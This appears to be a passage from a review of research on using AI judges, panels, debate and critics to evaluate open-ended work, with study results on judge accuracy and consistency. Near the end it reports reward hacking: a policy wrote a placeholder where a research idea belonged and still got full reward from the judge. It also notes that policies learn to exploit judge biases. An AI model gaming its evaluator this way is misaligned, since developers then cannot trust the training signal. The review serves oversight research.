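Developers most need AI judges for work that no program can grade, such as essays, research plans, medical advice and long agent transcripts. Elasky and colleagues name creative writing and experiment design as areas where models lag. But the debates in their paper covered only code and logic, and Kenton and colleagues trained only on mathematics. The evidence on open-ended work comes from other studies, which first had to find something to check the judge against.

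### Substitutes for an answer key

Ratings by experts or ordinary readers can substitute for an answer key, but people often disagree, and some questions have no clear answer. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that some summaries are neither clearly faithful to their source nor clearly unfaithful. If researchers require a yes-or-no label for such a summary, they count one reasonable verdict as an error. Raters may also share the AI judge's preference for confident prose, in which case their agreement with the judge hides its mistake.

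Researchers can also plant errors in sound work, or ask specialists to mark the errors in existing work, and then count how many the judge finds. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) supplies annotated errors. This method tests only for known flaws. A planted error may be easier to spot than one a model makes naturally, and a research plan with no marked errors can still be pointless.

Rubrics are another substitute, but an essay can meet every criterion and still be dull. According to *RLAC* (2025), the list of criteria for a long answer can also be endless, and the best way to combine them changes from prompt to prompt.

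The most direct evidence of whether a label is right is what happens later, such as whether a research plan led to a discovery or a patient recovered after following medical advice. But outcomes may arrive long after training, and they depend partly on luck and on who carried out the plan. Plans that nobody tries have no outcome, so researchers can't find out whether the judge was right to reject them.

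### Panels of different models

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller, diverse models. If the models make different mistakes, a vote should cancel out many of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that these panels outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

Kohli measured how different the mistakes really are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

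$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and gives Kohli's estimate of how much accuracy the panel lost because the judges' errors were not independent.

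| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Loss from shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using more elaborate statistics, recovered at most 11% of the loss.

Comparing a panel with its best member is a strict test, because a developer can't identify that member without an answer key. The nine judges averaged 67.5% individually on MNLI, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge, which would reconcile the two results.

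Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items, and about 9% of those verdicts disagreed with the human labels, though some may have been defensible readings. When all nine judges erred, about half the time they saw a contradiction where most people did not. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel is likely to miss the same error, then checks the risky acceptances against evidence.

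Panels that grade with rubrics have the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that juries did not clearly outperform their best single judge on any of seven sets of graded answers. A cheaper specialised judge called Jev made 83 errors with high confidence, and the typical mark from three stronger language models had the same error in 82 of those cases.

### Discussion among judges

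Judges on a panel can also read one another's reasons before deciding. ChatEval, a 2024 system, gave several copies of a model different roles and had them discuss an answer's quality. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that such discussion raised the judges' correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge.

Later work found that discussion can make a judge's verdicts less stable. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had a judge score two answers, read a critic's response and revise or keep its scores, for three rounds. They repeated each evaluation after a change that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the answers, padding one of them, or adding a statement that most people preferred one, and measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

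Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing of judge and critic, and further rounds did little to restore it. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles, its consistency when the order of the answers was swapped fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on one benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.65 after three rounds with a copy of itself as critic, but rose to 0.83 when the critic was a model altered to ignore the order of the answers. A critic can therefore pass its own bias to the judge or help correct the judge's bias.

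Random changes of verdict would also produce the fall in consistency that Ma and colleagues describe as an amplification of bias. Suppose discussion flips a two-way verdict at random 10% of the time. Two identical runs would then agree in only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases, even without any bias. The researchers also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which probably made the verdicts less stable. The distinction matters in training because a policy can learn to exploit a bias, whereas random errors mostly slow learning.

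Ma and colleagues also tested a *meta-judge*, which reads several independent verdicts and then gives its own. Its consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's. The meta-judge was less sensitive to order when it read more verdicts.

Discussion also pushes judges in the minority to change their answers. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (26% against 18%). The reverse was true in seven-judge panels that mixed models, where minorities gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28%.

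Majority voting avoided some of this pressure. After reading the debates, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 54% of the time by majority vote and 44% when they had to agree. All these judges were prompted to hold particular beliefs, so the figures are better evidence of conformity than of how accurate an ordinary panel would be.

### The same number of independent votes

A discussion uses several model calls, and several independent answers might work just as well. Huang and colleagues raised this problem for reasoning tasks in 2024. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested it on seven benchmarks and concluded that majority voting accounts for most of the gain from discussion. Voting alone raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62.0% to 72.4% for a second model.

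*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round discussion among three small models with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics, 6.6 on exam questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But it did no better than the majority vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each model had to reread what the others had written.

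Through discussion, teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. But independent voting did as well with the same number of answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

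There is at least one exception. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models inferred product attributes that a listing did not state. With ten calls each, debate was right 87.9% of the time, a majority vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. Debate may help more when a model has to notice an indirect clue, but the lead over voting is small and comes from only one task.

Most of these tasks ask models to produce a single right answer. For essays or research plans, judges would vote on the label instead, and a vote cannot correct an error that most judges share. Still, a developer who finds that debate beats one verdict should check that it also beats a vote over as many verdicts as the same compute would produce.

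### Critiques as an aid to an evaluator

A critic can also help an evaluator without arguing for either side. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed people model-written critiques of summaries, which helped them find about 50% more flaws than they found unaided, according to *FindTheFlaws*. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in 2024. Finding more flaws may not improve the overall verdict, because a critic that raises more real flaws may also raise more false ones.

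The critique itself may be hard to judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) therefore had people evaluate other people's answers, then critiques of those answers, then critiques of those critiques. With similar effort, people did better when they evaluated the higher-order critiques than when they assessed the answers directly. The researchers then had people evaluate chains of critiques written by AI, on tasks where the AI outperformed the average person.

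### Debates about contested claims

Public controversies are closer to open-ended work than mathematics is, because people arrive with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged whether claims were true, both before and after questioning either one GPT-4o consultant or two opposing GPT-4o debaters. The models could cite sources. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

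Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate improved accuracy about as much for people with mainstream views as for sceptics. With consultancy, accuracy fell by 7.5 points among people with mainstream views and rose by 5 points among sceptics.

According to the published session counts, when the consultant defended the wrong position, judges' accuracy fell from 61% at the start of the session to 37% at the end. In debates, judges ended up right 70% of the time. An opponent gave people considerable protection from one-sided persuasion, at least on claims with evidence that someone could cite.

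AI judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after debates and about 52% after consultancies. GPT-4o reached 69.8% after debates, and 78.5% when it judged in the persona of a human participant and the debaters knew that persona. However, Rahman and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy rather than with an AI judge working alone. Carro and colleagues did compare debate with a lone AI judge, and their results were mixed.

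Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's understanding of a topic or just their answer to one question. Some participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, similar to the result when the question stayed the same, but the increase was not statistically significant.

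People's confidence was more useful. After people read a debate, 61% of their verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those they gave with at least 75% confidence. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as labels, but that would mean discarding most verdicts.

### Checkable objections and persuasive ones

The case for expecting debate to work on open-ended tasks is that a critic can turn a broad judgement into a narrow claim. A judge may not know whether a biography is accurate, but can look up whether its subject was born in 1867. *RLAC* uses this idea in training. An answer $a$ to a prompt $s$ meets every criterion $c$ only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

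$$\prod_{c} R(s,a,c) = \min_{c} R(s,a,c)$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A critic names one likely failure, and an outside validator checks only that failure. If the failure is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

For eight-sentence biographies, the validator checked the critic's chosen fact against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of right and wrong facts in biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

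| Source of reward | Right facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses a fact to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic greatly reduced the work of checking and slightly improved precision. But the validator was essential. When random rulings replaced the validator's, the precision of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

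*RLAC* also tests whether the critic has to learn. On biographies, Qwen3-4B reached a precision of 0.825 with a frozen critic, about the same as with a learning critic (0.817). But it did so partly by saying less. Its correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas with a learning critic they rose to 21.6. On code, the frozen critic's success rate at exposing errors fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds. The resulting policy scored 92.1% on HumanEval, against 93.3% with a learning critic, a difference of two problems out of 164. The biography results are stronger evidence that a policy learns to avoid a fixed critic's objections.

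The opposite view is that persuasion will decide the debate when an objection can't be answered with facts. Wells and colleagues' critic learned to call every mathematical solution incomplete, but a proposer can at least answer that by pointing to the finished proof. A proposer has no such proof to point to when a critic calls an essay underdeveloped or a research plan unambitious. A critic that learned to make these complaints about everything could lower all scores without helping the judge tell good work from bad.

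*MADRAG* (2026) gives this view some support. In its essay-scoring system, an advocate defends an essay, a sceptic replies and a judge gives the marks. When the judge read only the sceptic's comments, its marks barely agreed with the reference marks. A second round of argument also sharply reduced agreement. These models were not trained to persuade the judge, so critics trained to win might reduce agreement further. However, the sceptic may only have made the judge too severe, which would do little harm in training if better essays still scored higher.

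Both views can be right about different parts of the same task. A critic may help a judge check the sources in a research plan but not help it decide whether the research question is worth asking. If the reward covers only the checkable parts, training will favour plans that are easy to defend, just as the frozen critic favoured biographies that said less. Long agent transcripts might suit debate better because a critic can point to specific actions, but no known study has compared judges' accuracy on them with and without debate.

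### Training on labels for research ideas

No known study of work without checkable answers has compared a policy trained on labels from opposing debaters with one trained on single-judge labels. In the closest study, *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to propose research ideas. They took questions from recent machine-learning papers and rewarded an idea if its method matched the paper's. Two "analysts" compared the idea with the paper's abstract and discussed it, and an "evaluator" gave the verdict. All three were copies of gpt-oss-120b, and the analysts did not have to defend opposite sides.

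The judge therefore had a reference answer, which makes its task much easier than assessing an idea on its merits. A good idea that differs from the published one gets no reward. Even with the reference answer, policies learned to exploit the judge during development. One wrote a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", where the idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea itself, matched it to the abstract and gave full reward.

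Salimi and colleagues tested versions of the judge on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. When a single judge accepted an idea, it was right 85% of the time. This rose to 91% with one analyst and 100% with two, but the final system recognised only 30% of the real matches. Rad and colleagues' $J$ would be 0.30, which is high enough for the policy to improve, though slowly.

The perfect score may overstate the system's accuracy. If about half of the 177 ideas were real matches, the system accepted only about 27, so a true error rate of 10% among accepted ideas is still plausible. The researchers also used the same 177 ideas to choose between versions of the judge, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score.

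Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model, but scored slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it picked as the most novel, so some of its lead may come from that selection. Salimi and colleagues did not report results for a policy trained with the single judge, so the contribution of the analysts' discussion is unknown.
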